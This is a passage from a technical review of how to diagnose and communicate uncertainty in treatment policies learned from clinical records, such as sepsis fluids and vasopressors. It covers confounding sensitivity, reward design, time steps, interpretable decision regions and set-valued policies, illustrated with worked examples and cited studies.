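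More data may also help less than expected. If the four-point difference between fluids and a vasopressor for patient B were real, a study would need about 2,250 similar patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The analyst can include more patients by defining the state more loosely, but may then group together people who need different treatments. B's doctor has to decide today in any case, and should be told that the records do not support a preference for either treatment.

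### A hidden reason for the choice

No test on the same records can detect a hidden factor, such as a doctor's unrecorded impression of the patient's strength. But an analyst can calculate how strongly such a factor would have to influence treatment before it could reverse the recommendation.

The usual tool is the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how far a hidden factor can shift the odds of treatment. Let e(x) be the probability that a patient with recorded state x received the treatment, and e(x, u) the probability for someone who also knows the hidden factor u. The model assumes that

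1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. If Γ = 2, a patient whose records imply a 50% chance of treatment may actually have had a chance anywhere from 33% to 67%.

By Bayes' rule, this limit on the odds implies that, among patients who did not receive a treatment, the share who would have died on it is between 1/Γ and Γ times the share who died among those who received it. The same limits hold for survival.

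Patient C's estimated death rates are 30% on a vasopressor alone and 39% on both treatments, the second-ranked option. If half of the patients in this comparison received each option and Γ = 1.5, the patients who received both treatments might have died at a rate of 20% to 45% on a vasopressor alone. Averaging this with the 30% rate among those who did receive it alone gives an overall death rate of 25% to 37.5%. The same steps give 32.5% to 48.8% for both treatments. The estimated nine-point advantage of a vasopressor alone could therefore be anything from a five-point disadvantage to a 24-point advantage, even before accounting for sampling error.

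The lead first disappears at Γ = 1.3, the ratio of 39 to 30. A hidden factor that raised the chance of treatment from 50% to 57% could be enough to remove the lead, so patient C's case is much less clear than it appeared from the original intervals. For patient A, the lead disappears at 1.06, mostly because of the tie between the options, so it makes sense to check for ties before looking for confounding.

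*B-Learner* (Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to judge which values of Γ are plausible. The analyst leaves out a recorded factor, measures how far the odds of treatment shift, and asks experts whether an unrecorded factor could matter as much. If leaving out one blood test shifted the odds by a factor of 1.6, patient C's threshold of 1.3 would offer little reassurance.

In one simulation by Jesson and colleagues, underestimating Γ led to a much larger error than overestimating it. The simulation used a rule that treats a patient only if the whole interval favours treatment. The error was 3.99 on the study's scale when the rule assumed a Γ of 1.6 and the true value was about 4.5, compared with 0.38 when the rule assumed 4.5 and the true value was 1.6. Overestimating Γ can still harm patients, because the rule then leaves untreated some who would have benefited.

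Jesson and colleagues also combined hidden confounding and the two data shortages in a single interval. They calculated bounds on the treatment effect for each network in an ensemble, averaged them, and moved each averaged bound outwards by two standard deviations. The interval is wide where the networks disagree or where a hidden factor could matter.

They tested it on data from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a trial of intensive support for premature babies. The benchmark simulates each child's outcome with and without treatment, so the right recommendation is known. The team hid one recorded factor from the models, ranked the children by the Γ at which the interval first included zero, and withheld recommendations for those with the lowest values. As the team withheld more recommendations, the error rate among the rest fell. Ranking by sampling uncertainty alone reduced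 errors moderately. Ranking by hidden confounding alone also helped, but accounting for all the sources of ignorance worked best.

Oprescu and colleagues repeated the test with the B-Learner, a method that can use almost any prediction model and is designed to give the narrowest bounds the assumption allows. Its neural-network version performed very similarly to the method of Jesson and colleagues, and both did better than the other methods tested. Jesson and Shalit worked on both studies, so the replication was not fully independent. It supports using confounding bounds, but the team left out the ensembles to save computation and so did not retest the benefit of combining the bounds with the networks' disagreement. Both studies used simulated outcomes and a single choice between treatment and no treatment, which is simpler than a series of decisions about fluids and vasopressors.

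If a plausible hidden factor could reverse a recommendation, the most useful step is to ask clinicians what they saw when they chose the treatment, and to start recording it. Until that information is available, evidence from randomised trials should count for more than the policy's estimated gap between treatments.

### Doubt about the causal model itself

A series of treatments makes hidden confounding harder to handle because earlier treatments can change the hidden factor. For example, a patient's unrecorded strength may influence the first dose and then change because of it. Statisticians call a treatment policy a dynamic treatment regime. *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Saghafian, 2023) uses "ambiguity" to mean not knowing which causal model produced the data. A causal model describes how recorded and unrecorded factors affect treatments and outcomes. The paper distinguishes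 ambiguity from risk, the randomness that remains even when the model is known.

Saghafian evaluates each policy under a "cloud" of possible causal models and combines the worst and best results. For a single decision, the rule amounts to

value(a) = α · (lowest value across the models) + (1 − α) · (highest value across the models)

where α is the user's degree of pessimism. Suppose that patient C's survival on a vasopressor is 0.70 in a model without hidden confounding and 0.60 in a model where doctors gave it to stronger patients. Suppose also that giving both treatments yields 0.61 in either model. The rule recommends a vasopressor unless α is above 0.9, so only a very pessimistic doctor would choose both. If all the models favoured the same treatment, the causal model would be ambiguous but the choice of action would not.

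Using over 63,000 Mayo Clinic observations of kidney-transplant patients who developed diabetes, Saghafian estimated that the learned policies would improve on existing practice by 10% to 42%, depending on the method and on α. In simulations, the policies did less than 0.6% worse than an imaginary decision-maker who knew the true model. The clinical estimates come from observational records, and the approach protects patients only if the cloud contains a model reasonably close to the truth.

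### One state, different patients

Two treatments can also have nearly equal values because the state groups together patients who need different treatments. Suppose half the patients in A's state have weak hearts. In this invented example, their survival probability is 0.74 with fluids and 0.86 with a vasopressor, while the other half's is 0.90 with fluids and 0.76 with a vasopressor. The averages are 0.82 and 0.81, the same as patient A's values. Choosing by heart function would raise average survival to 0.88, but treating the two options as interchangeable would miss that gain.

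Data from more patients in the same state would only make this misleading tie look more certain. The analyst has to divide the state by a measurement that might explain why patients respond differently, such as an ultrasound of the heart, and estimate the values again in each part. If a different action has the higher value in each part, the measurement belongs in the state. If doctors also used it to choose treatment, leaving it out confounded the original comparison too.

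This search can find differences that aren't there. Among 20 independent divisions that make no real difference, about one will look significant at the usual 5% level. It is safer to choose a few divisions on medical grounds, then check any difference found on patients the search did not use. In the stroke registry, Rhee found that the estimated treatment effect differed by a factor of 4.6 between groups with different stroke severities, although the average improvement was indistinguishable from zero. Rhee rightly presents this as a hypothesis for a trial. Sometimes the measurement is missing from the records, and the only way to learn whether it matters is to start collecting it.

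### A reward that omits harm or includes severity

A tie in survival may break once the reward counts side effects. Suppose that fluid collects on the lungs in 5% of patients like A who receive fluids and 1% of those who receive a vasopressor. Let w be how bad this complication is compared with death. The two options then have equal value when

0.82 − 0.05w = 0.81 − 0.01w

which gives w = 0.25. Anyone who considers the complication more than a quarter as bad as death should prefer the vasopressor. To check for this cause, the analyst varies the weights and sees whether the ranking changes within a range that clinicians find reasonable. Estimating survival and each important complication separately is often more useful than settling on one weight, because patients differ in what they are willing to risk.

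The choice of reward can also make a learned policy appear better than doctors. Rhee based the reward for stroke treatment mainly on disability three months later, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The learned policy scored 0.0069 above the doctors (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the difference to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), which many readers would accept as strong evidence.

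However, disability after three months depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Rhee trained another model to predict each patient's disability from facts known before treatment, and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. After Rhee also corrected the deterioration penalty this way, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291), which is compatible with no improvement.

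Subtracting a prediction that is fixed before treatment should lower the value of every policy by the same amount and leave the difference between them unchanged. The difference shrank, which suggests that the original estimate had not fully separated the severity of the stroke from the effect of the drugs. The corrected reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, which may explain part of the decrease. Rhee describes the correction as a stress test and doesn't claim that it reveals the true treatment effect.

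The uncorrected result had passed a common check for hidden confounding, with an E-value of 18.37. The E-value measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a result away, but stroke severity was recorded. Rhee also calculated the E-value from the estimate divided by its standard error, so adding patients would raise it without reducing confounding.

The outcome may also be a poor match for the treatment. These drugs mainly prevent another stroke, while disability after three months largely reflects the first one. Rhee analysed recurrent strokes directly and found no significant reduction. If a gap shrinks after the analyst removes the part of the reward that was predictable before treatment, the recommendation needs support from an outcome closer to the treatment's purpose.

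### Choices made in building the policy

The remaining cause is the learning method. In *Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?*, Bouvier and colleagues (2024) used 22 methods to learn individualised treatment rules, which are policies for a single decision, from data from two randomised trials. Some methods estimated how much each patient would benefit and recommended treatment if the estimate was positive, while others learned the rule directly. The resulting rules often disagreed about which patients to treat, although similar methods agreed more. Because the trials assigned treatment at random, doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment cannot explain the disagreement. All the rules performed poorly on patients not used to build them, so there is little reason to look for one method that was right.

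Designers of sequential policies must also choose the length of a time step. Most sepsis studies followed the AI Clinician in using four-hour steps. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. They used two versions of one algorithm, one that estimated the clinicians' behaviour policy from the most similar past cases and another that used a neural network.

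The effect of step length depended on whether the policy was learned with the similar-cases version or the neural network. On hourly test data, the eight-hour policy had the lowest estimated survival of the four with the similar-cases version (93.3%) and the highest with the neural network (96.4%), compared with 94.1% for clinicians. The 96.4% estimate rests on the equivalent of only about 16 patient records, so it may be largely due to chance. Sun and Tang favour steps of one or two hours with the similar-cases version, which was more stable overall, but the uncertainty intervals for many of their policies overlap.

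Long steps can also reverse cause and effect. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) examined intensive-care patients on insulin drips in MIMIC-IV. When staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, they typically did so within about 14 minutes, so both events usually fell into the same step. A common procedure links each action to measurements from the previous step, to avoid using information from after the action. The high reading then appears to follow the insulin increase that it prompted. This reversal affected more than 70% of the pairs of high readings and insulin increases. If the same thing happened with blood pressure, a vasopressor would seem to cause the low pressure that led doctors to give it, and its action value would be too low.

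Frost and colleagues then trained policies on data from simulated patients with diabetes and tested them in the simulator. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the policy that generated the data. Retrospective evaluation did not detect this, and it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The simulated decisions were between 10 minutes and two hours apart, so each four-hour step merged at least two decisions. The loss in performance may be smaller where treatment changes less often. Even so, the result weakens comparisons such as Sun and Tang's, because they also estimate performance from records divided into steps.

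To check for this cause, an analyst can refit the policy with different random starts, a different kind of algorithm and a different time step, then count how many patients get a different recommendation. For A, a change between fluids and a vasopressor matters little if the tie is real. For B, a change is another sign of sparse data. For C, a change would point to a fault in the method or the data, because the estimates suggest that one action is clearly better. Where possible, the analyst should keep the original decision times. Recommendations that depend on a technical choice should be presented to the clinician as uncertain.

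### From sign to next step

Several causes can affect the same patient, so the analyst should continue through the table after finding one that fits.

| Observed sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap, narrow intervals, difference almost certainly within the margin | Near-equivalent treatments | Check for subgroups and side effects, then offer both options |
| Every action value near 0, or every one near 1 | No treatment changes the outcome | Near 0: look for survivors and withdrawn care, and study earlier decisions. Near 1: choose the least burdensome option |
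| Wide interval and few similar patients for one option | Insufficient overlap | Seek records from hospitals that use it more; leave today's choice to the clinician |
| Few similar patients on any option | Insufficient similarity | Seek records from hospitals that see such patients; leave today's choice to the clinician |
| Clear gap that disappears at a Γ clinicians find plausible | Hidden confounding | Record the missing factor and look for trial evidence |
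| Gap opens in opposite directions when a measurement divides the state | Different patients in one state | Confirm in other patients, then add the measurement to the state |
| Ranking changes when the reward counts a complication | Missing side effects | Estimate each outcome separately and ask what the patient prefers |
| Advantage shrinks after removing what was predictable before treatment | Severity in the reward | Test an outcome closer to what the treatment should change |
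| Recommendation changes with the algorithm, random start or step length | Dependence on the method | Restore the original timing where possible and mark the recommendation as uncertain |

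## Describing the ambiguous patients in terms a clinician can check

The scores and checks described so far apply to one patient state at a time, and a hospital's records hold hundreds of thousands of patient-hours, too many to review individually. But an intensive-care doctor can read descriptions of 20 patient groups, recognise the kinds of patients they describe and judge whether the advice for each group makes sense. Zhang and colleagues form such groups from moments when similar patients received different treatments. Other researchers look for patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see, or fit a decision tree to clinicians' choices.

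### From 102,844 time points to 19 regions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account of the decision-region method in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*. They used 15,653 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, each with at least three readings of mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat) below 65 mmHg. They divided the first 72 hours into hourly steps, set aside a quarter of the stays for testing and kept only the hours with pressure below 65 mmHg, which left 102,844 time points for training.

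The first step is to decide which patients count as similar. From 123 variables, the team picked the 20 that best predicted treatment and added others that clinicians considered important. They then learned a similarity measure:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖w ⊙ x − w ⊙ x′‖²)

Here x and x′ are the measurements of two patients, and w ⊙ x multiplies each measurement by a learned weight. Identical patients have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as patients differ more. Training chooses the weights that best predict what clinicians did. If doctors treat patients with high lactate (a sign that organs lack oxygen) differently, lactate gets a large weight. Patients therefore count as similar when they match on the measurements that guided their doctors. A measurement that doctors ignored gets little weight, even if it determines who benefits from fluids.

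Next, the method looks for decision points, which need at least 20 neighbours (time points with a similarity of at least 0.95) on each of at least two treatments. The policy can later recommend only treatments with at least 20 neighbours. By the earlier calculation, patient B's intervals correspond to about 240 similar patients on fluids, 190 on no treatment, 60 on both and 19 on a vasopressor alone. B would be a decision point, but the method would drop the option of a vasopressor alone because it is one patient short.

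The third step groups the decision points into regions. The algorithm starts with all of them in one cluster and keeps splitting any cluster in which a variable's average differs by more than 1 between patients on different treatments. The team had standardised the variables, so a difference of 1 is presumably one standard deviation. This limit is loose enough that, if lactate had a standard deviation of 3 mmol/L, patients on a vasopressor could average almost 3 mmol/L more than patients on fluids in the same region.

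The algorithm also splits a cluster if more than 20% of the trajectories that leave it return within three steps. Otherwise, the computed policy could appear to keep a patient cycling through the same region without ever reaching death or discharge.

The regions then become the states of a small decision process. The team removed all hours outside the regions and merged consecutive hours in one region into a single visit. They estimated the chance of moving from region x to region x′ after treatment a by counting:

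T(x′ | x, a) = (visits to x with treatment a that led to x′) / (all visits to x with treatment a)

Each patient's path ends in "alive" or "dead". With so few states, a standard algorithm called value iteration finds the best policy exactly. It starts from arbitrary values and updates them with the action-value formula until they stop changing.

The merging step combines everything a patient received during a visit into one treatment, so someone who got fluids, failed to respond and then got a vasopressor counts as having received both, while someone who recovered after the fluids counts as fluids only. The label therefore depends partly on how the patient responded, which can make "both" look worse than it is. Merging can also make "both" look better than it is, because a patient has to live long enough to receive the second treatment.

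The result was 19 regions where at least two treatments had each been given to more than 10 patients. Ten patients are very few for judging a treatment. If three of the ten died, the 95% confidence interval for the death rate would run from about 7% to 65%.

### How the policies scored

Zhang and colleagues computed three policies. The first was rewarded for survival, the second for a low death rate in the patient's region, and the third mainly for higher blood pressure. They scored all three on the test patients with a measure that combines blood pressure during the stay with survival. The best possible score is 0.

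| Policy | Estimated score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Rewarded for blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
| Rewarded for a low death rate | −0.48 | 785 |
| Rewarded for survival | −0.30 | 705 |

The effective sample size is how many patients' worth of information remain after reweighting the records to match the policy's choices. It stays high here because the policies can choose only among treatments that clinicians often gave. The team also capped the largest weights, which raises the effective sample size but adds some bias.

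An off-policy score like this can't establish that a policy is safe, and the team treats it only as a reason for clinicians to look more closely. The team ran the method several times, changing the features after each round of clinicians' comments, and the survival policy's advantage over current practice rose from 0.15 in an earlier round to 0.37. If they used the same test patients each time, part of that rise may come from fitting the choice of features to those patients.

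### What clinicians can see in a region

For each region, clinicians saw the average measurements, the treatments doctors had given, the recommended treatment and where patients went next. A vasopressor, alone or with fluids, was doctors' most common treatment in 10 of the 19 regions, while the learned policies recommended a vasopressor in seven or eight regions.

In region 2, blood pressure was slightly low, but lactate, urine output and oxygen needs were unremarkable. Doctors tended to give vasopressors. The policy rewarded for blood pressure also recommended them, while the other two recommended no treatment. Vasopressors raise blood pressure, so a clinician can easily see that the disagreement is about whether the low pressure was harming the patient.

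The policies' recommendations in regions 6 and 7 are harder to accept. Doctors chose between a vasopressor alone and a vasopressor with fluid, while the policies tended to recommend both treatments. Patients in region 6 had already received a lot of fluid and needed a high concentration of oxygen, so their doctors may have feared that more fluid would collect on the lungs. None of the three rewards accounts for this complication unless it affects blood pressure or survival. Patients in region 7 had already received high doses of vasopressors, and the team suggests that doctors hesitated to continue them, but this explains little because doctors there leaned towards a vasopressor alone. Merged visits might also have influenced the policies' recommendations in both regions.

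Patients in regions 17 and 18 had the lowest blood pressure. Doctors were split on how to treat them, while two of the policies recommended no treatment. Treatment may not help in these states, or doctors may have left untreated the patients who seemed most likely to recover on their own, which would make doing nothing look good. This evidence doesn't justify withholding a vasopressor, and few clinicians would do so. It is useful for identifying patients whose records deserve a closer look.

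Zhang and colleagues tried to learn the doctors' reasons by reading the notes of 50 patients whose treatment differed from the recommendation. The doctors had written down plans, such as reducing the vasopressor "as tolerated", but had not explained specific choices. The three individual cases in the paper are more informative. In two of them, blood pressure had probably dropped because of sedation for a breathing tube, and the team's variables don't include sedation. A clinician who notices this has found a variable that might belong in the patient state, and a table of action values would not have revealed it.

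### Patients whose treatment depends on the doctor

Decision regions mix differences in doctors' habits with differences caused by information missing from the records. In *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance*, Lim, Ji and colleagues (2021) look only for differences in habit, by searching for a group of patients for whom a different decision-maker would have made a different decision.

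The difficulty is that each patient sees only one doctor, and each doctor may have only a handful of patients in the data. Lim and colleagues avoid modelling each doctor separately by using this quantity:

Q(S, G) = average over patients in S of (Y − E[Y | X]) · G

Y is 1 if the patient received the treatment and 0 if not, E[Y | X] is the average decision for patients with the same measurements X, and G is 1 for doctors in a chosen group and 0 for the rest. Suppose two doctors each see half of the patients like A, and half of all these patients receive a vasopressor. If the first doctor gives it to 80% of their patients and the second to 20%, putting only the first doctor in the group gives Q = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If both doctors give it to 50%, Q is 0, even though similar patients still receive different treatments. Zhang and colleagues' method would identify a decision region in both cases.

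The algorithm starts with all patients and predicts each treatment decision from the measurements alone. It groups together the doctors who treated more often than predicted, then fits a second model to find the patients for whom this excess is largest. It keeps a fixed fraction of patients, those with the largest excess, regroups the doctors using only these patients, and repeats until the selected region of patients stops changing. If the second model is a small decision tree, its rules give a readable description of the region.

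Lim and colleagues applied this to the choice of first drug for type 2 diabetes, using data from a US health insurer on 3,576 patients at 176 practices. The choice was between metformin, which is usually recommended, and other common drugs. The tree described the region of disagreement with two kidney measurements, eGFR (the estimated rate at which the kidneys filter blood) and creatinine (a waste product they remove). The region consisted of patients with an eGFR below 71.5 and patients with both an eGFR above 98.5 and creatinine above 0.815 mg/dL.

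A doctor can easily understand the first part, because metformin carries a risk for people with weak kidneys and guidance was lacking for the lowest values. The second part is more puzzling, because these patients had no obvious reason to avoid metformin, yet some doctors prescribed it only 78% of the time on average.

The method assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both which doctor a patient sees and what the doctor decides. If patients with unrecorded digestive trouble, which metformin can worsen, gathered at one practice, its doctors' choices would wrongly look like personal preference. An intensive-care rota probably comes closer to meeting the assumption than a clinic that patients choose. The method handles only two options at a time, and it doesn't use outcomes, so it cannot show which doctors were right.

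### Reading clinicians' choices from a tree

A decision tree sorts patients by a series of thresholds, and each end point, or leaf, is a group with a ready-made description. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, fit such trees to clinicians' decisions. At each branching point, the probability of going right is

p = σ(w · x + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability, and w and b are learned. For display, they keep only the largest weight, which leaves a threshold on one measurement. The tree grows a new branch only if this improves predictions on held-out data. Each leaf also passes on a summary of the patient's history, so the thresholds that matter can change from one visit to the next.

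This design separates two kinds of doubt. A patient close to several thresholds could belong to more than one leaf, so the description is uncertain. Even when a patient clearly belongs to one leaf, clinicians may treat the patients in that group in different ways. Pace and colleagues examined when doctors ordered brain scans for 1,625 people in an Alzheimer's study. The tree gave clear conditions for not ordering a scan once dementia was diagnosed, but both kinds of doubt were greater about when to order one.

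The study also flagged visits at which the tree predicted a scan with at least 90% certainty but the doctor did not order one. These made up 8.4% of all visits. If the tree were well calibrated, at most one in ten predictions this confident would be wrong, so it would have to make them at 84% or more of all visits. That seems unlikely, because when a visit with a scan was compared with one without, the tree ranked the visit with the scan higher only 62% of the time. Some visits were probably flagged because the tree was overconfident, and a hospital shouldn't treat them as lapses in care.

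Five British clinicians rated how well they could understand each model out of 10, giving 9.3 to a simple tree without patient history, 8.3 to POETREE and 0.3 to a neural network. The simple tree predicted clinicians' decisions about scans barely better than chance, so a group description can be easy to understand and still describe clinicians' behaviour badly.

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* uses ordinary decision trees and recommends the most common treatment in each leaf. Patients in a leaf had similar chances of each treatment. If the patient state includes every factor that affected both treatment and outcome, differences in treatment within a leaf reflect doctors' habits. For rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic inflammation of the joints, the method first predicts whether a patient will change drugs and then which drug comes next, because a single tree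 would mostly split patients by their current drug, which most stay on.

Following the most common treatment improved the estimated disease-activity score by an average of 1.8 points across 50 random splits of the arthritis data, which covered 1,565 patients. The effective sample size was 406, compared with 3 to 7 for policies from reinforcement learning. For sepsis, the estimates correspond to 87.1% survival, against 85.8% under current practice, with an effective sample size of 64. The results varied so much between splits that this difference means little. A policy of choosing treatments at random had the highest estimated survival, about 99%, but its effective sample size was only 1.6 patients. A clinician who sees a score for a patient group should always see the effective sample size next to it.

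*Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025) also describes groups by prototypes, real patients who each represent many similar ones. Doctors are used to reasoning from cases, and the average of a region may not resemble any patient in it. About 10 prototypes were enough to predict sepsis treatment accurately. However, in a simulation where the true behaviour policy was known, prototype models distorted the weights used in off-policy evaluation more than an ordinary neural network did, and the distortion grew with the number of decisions. A set of prototypes small enough for clinicians to discuss may therefore be too crude for evaluating a policy.

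### Clinician disagreement is different from model uncertainty

All these methods start from what clinicians did, so they can overlook patients for whom the outcome estimates are poor. The reason is visible in the standard error of the difference between two treatments:

standard error = √( v / (n · p · (1 − p)) )

Here n is the number of similar patients who received either treatment, p is the share who received the first, and v is the variance of the outcome, about 0.2 if 70% survive. For a given n, the standard error is smallest when clinicians split evenly between the two treatments, but n matters as much. With 20 patients on each treatment, the standard error is 0.14, and the 95% interval extends 28 percentage points to either side. With 5,000 patients, the interval extends less than five points to either side, even though clinicians gave only 8% of them a vasopressor.

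| | Difference estimated precisely | Difference estimated poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians split between the two options** | Patients A and C, with about 900 or more similar patients on each leading option. For A, choose by preference. For C, ask why so many doctors chose the other option, then consider a trial or a guideline. | Rare patients, for example 20 on each option. Leave the choice to the clinician, and combine records from several hospitals or propose a trial. |
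| **Clinicians nearly always choose one** | Common patients, for example 4,600 on fluids and 400 on a vasopressor. Follow usual care. If the estimates favour the rare option, find out what was special about the 400 before believing them. | Patient B, comparing fluids with a vasopressor alone. Follow usual care unless the clinician sees a reason not to, and seek records from hospitals that use the other option more. |

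The decision-region rule counts the patients on each treatment but doesn't measure how evenly clinicians split. A list of regions can therefore include patients from the top row and from the bottom-left cell without showing which cell they belong to. The list also leaves out comparisons like patient B's, where fewer than 20 similar patients received one of the options. To find these as well, an analyst can fit a small tree to the expected loss of each patient state, calculated before any rule removes rare treatments. A leaf might be labelled "over 75, weak heart, no vasopressor so far", with an average loss of three lives per 100 (an invented example). Clinicians can check this description in the same way as a decision region.

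### Whether the same groups would appear again

The main weakness of these groups is that they depend on the analyst's choices. In their 2021 preprint, Zhang and colleagues started from the same 15,653 stays but used 111 features and defined low blood pressure as a systolic pressure (the peak during a heartbeat) below 90 mmHg. They obtained 33 clusters instead of 19. Part of the difference may come from counting, since the later paper reports only regions with enough patients on at least two treatments. The 33 clusters ranged in size from 13 decision points to 117,730. The largest held about a fifth of all the patient-hours in the training data, which is too broad a group for a doctor to recognise as one type of patient.

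Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the decision points depend strongly on the features. In the 2022 paper, they tested the policy with three rewards and several discount factors and found mostly similar recommendations. But the method uses the reward and discount factor only after it has defined the regions, so these tests can't show whether the regions are stable.

A direct test is to take a bootstrap sample of patients, run the whole method again and match each original region to the most similar new one. The overlap is

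J = (patient-hours in both regions) / (patient-hours in either region)

If a region of 200 patient-hours shares 150 with a new region of 250, the two contain 300 distinct patient-hours, so J is 150/300, or 0.5. A region whose overlap averages 0.9 over perhaps 100 reruns is a dependable group, while one that averages 0.3 depends largely on which patients were sampled. Because resampling leaves some patients out, the analyst should count only patient-hours that could have entered both runs. Repeating the test with different features, similarity thresholds and blood-pressure limits shows which of these choices affect the regions.

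Patients can change groups between reruns and still get the same advice, so the analyst should also record how often each patient's recommendation stays the same across reruns. If region 6 loses a third of its patients in a rerun but nearly all of them still get the same advice, the boundary is unimportant. If their advice switches between a vasopressor alone and both treatments, the analyst should tell the clinician.

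Lim and colleagues also test whether the disagreement could have arisen by chance. They shuffle the doctors' names among the patients, rerun the search and see whether the real data produce a stronger result. This test doesn't work for decision regions, because shuffling treatments would make similar patients receive different treatments everywhere. Their other check, which fixes the description of the region and then measures disagreement in patients the search never used, can in principle be applied to decision regions. In the diabetes data, disagreement scored 0.092 in the region and 0.051 on average in random groups of the same size, with a standard deviation of 0.007. The random groups score above zero partly because some practices had so few test patients that they looked unusual by chance. Comparing the region with random groups is therefore more informative than its score alone.

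Patients from the same hospital are treated according to the same local habits, so a stronger test is to apply the descriptions, unchanged, to patients at another hospital. If doctors there also disagree about how to treat patients in region 6, the region probably reflects a real clinical question. If they all give a vasopressor alone, the disagreement was specific to the first hospital, but this doesn't show which treatment is better.

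For the last check, two clinicians can separately read a dozen cases from a region, without seeing its averages or the recommendation, and write down what the patients have in common. If their descriptions differ, the group is not yet one that a clinician can check, even if it is statistically stable. The analyst can then split the region or show individual cases instead.

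## Offering every treatment that is nearly as good as the best

When two treatments are nearly equivalent, as fluids and a vasopressor are for patient A, a set-valued policy lists both and leaves the choice to the doctor. One way to draw up the list is to include every treatment within a set margin of the best, such as 5%. But patients receive many treatments in a row, and the small losses from choosing slightly worse ones add up.

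### The worst case of a list

A list of treatments has no single value, because the outcome depends on which one the doctor picks now and which ones doctors pick later. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, therefore judge a list by its worst case. If π(s) is the set of actions listed in state s, then

V^π(s) = min Q^π(s, a) over all actions a in π(s)

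Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V^π(s′)]

These are the usual formulas for action values, except that they assume someone picks the worst listed action at every step. An analyst can compute the worst case with standard software by reversing the sign of every reward and finding the best policy among the listed actions, since that policy has the lowest value under the real rewards.

A set-valued policy is acceptable if its worst case stays close to the optimum in every state:

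V^π(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V*(s)

Here V*(s) is the value of following the best single-action policy from state s, and ζ is the margin. With ζ = 0.05, any sequence of listed treatments keeps at least 95% of the best achievable value.

Milani Fard and Pineau tried this on data from a trial of more than 4,000 patients with depression, who went through up to four treatment steps. The value was the chance of remission, and there were 19 treatments. For patients with the mildest symptoms at the second step, the list had one treatment at a margin of 1%, two at 1.5% and four at 2%. For those with the most severe symptoms, it had the same two treatments at all three margins. Milani Fard and Pineau suggest showing doctors the lists for several margins side by side, so that doctors can use a wider margin when they rely more on their own judgement.

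### A proportional margin or a fixed one

The margin could also be a fixed amount, such as five percentage points of survival. Tang and colleagues argue against this because the same loss can matter more to a sicker patient. Five points lower a survival probability of 0.90 to 0.85 but halve one of 0.10. A 5% proportional margin allows a loss of 4.5 points in the first case and half a point in the second. Milani Fard and Pineau also chose a proportional margin, but only because it made the derivations cleaner.

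The medical argument is weaker than it looks. A five-point drop in survival means five more deaths per 100 patients, however sick the patients are. A proportional margin is also lenient when survival is high. For a patient with a 98% chance of survival, a 5% margin accepts treatments that lower it to about 93%, which more than triples the risk of death.

Like the relative gap, a proportional margin depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. A 5% margin lets patient A's survival fall by 4.1 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only 1.6 points on the scale from −100 to 100. If the best treatment gives less than a 50% chance of survival, its value on the second scale is negative. Because 95% of a negative number is higher than the number itself, even the best treatment then fails the condition. Tang and colleagues note that their definition requires values of zero or more.

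### How small losses add up

The obvious way to build the list is to include every action whose ordinary action value is within the margin:

π(s) = all actions a with Q*(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V*(s)

This fails because Q* is calculated as if doctors will choose the best treatment at every later step, but the policy's lists also offer them other treatments. The table illustrates this with an invented patient who needs two treatments, four hours apart. It gives the survival probability for each combination.

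| First treatment | Better second treatment | Worse second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Vasopressor | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The best achievable survival is 0.80, so a 5% margin sets a floor of 0.76. At the first decision, a vasopressor goes on the list because its value is 0.77 if the better treatment follows. Four hours later, the best achievable value for a patient who started with a vasopressor is 0.77, so the floor falls to about 0.73 and the worse second treatment, at 0.74, also goes on the list. A doctor who picks a vasopressor and then the worse second treatment has followed the lists both times, but survival drops to 0.74, which is 7.5% below the original best.

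The loss can become much larger with more decisions. If each step gives up 5% of what is still achievable, 14 steps leave 49% of the original value, and a survival probability of 0.80 falls to 0.39. Losses can also accumulate with a fixed margin. Tang and colleagues show that if every listed action is at most ε below the best, the total loss can reach ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, the total can reach 100 times ε, so keeping it under five points requires listing only actions within 0.05 points of the best.

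There are two ways to repair the lists in the example. The policy could offer both first treatments but only the better second treatment after a vasopressor, or it could offer only fluids at first and both treatments later. Each version keeps survival at 0.77 or above, but combining them brings back the treatment sequence that lowers survival to 0.74. Milani Fard and Pineau use a similar example to show that valid lists can't simply be merged. Allowing an extra option in one state can use up the margin available in another.

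The time needed to find the policy with the most options overall can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In the depression data, which had 304 combinations of state and treatment, widening the margin from 0 to 2% raised the search time from 1.4 seconds to about two minutes. The method also needs a complete model of how patients change under treatment.

### Learning the lists from records

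Tang and colleagues avoid the search by learning the lists and their worst-case values together, directly from recorded transitions. They call the rule near-greedy:

π(s) = all actions a with Q^π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V*(s)

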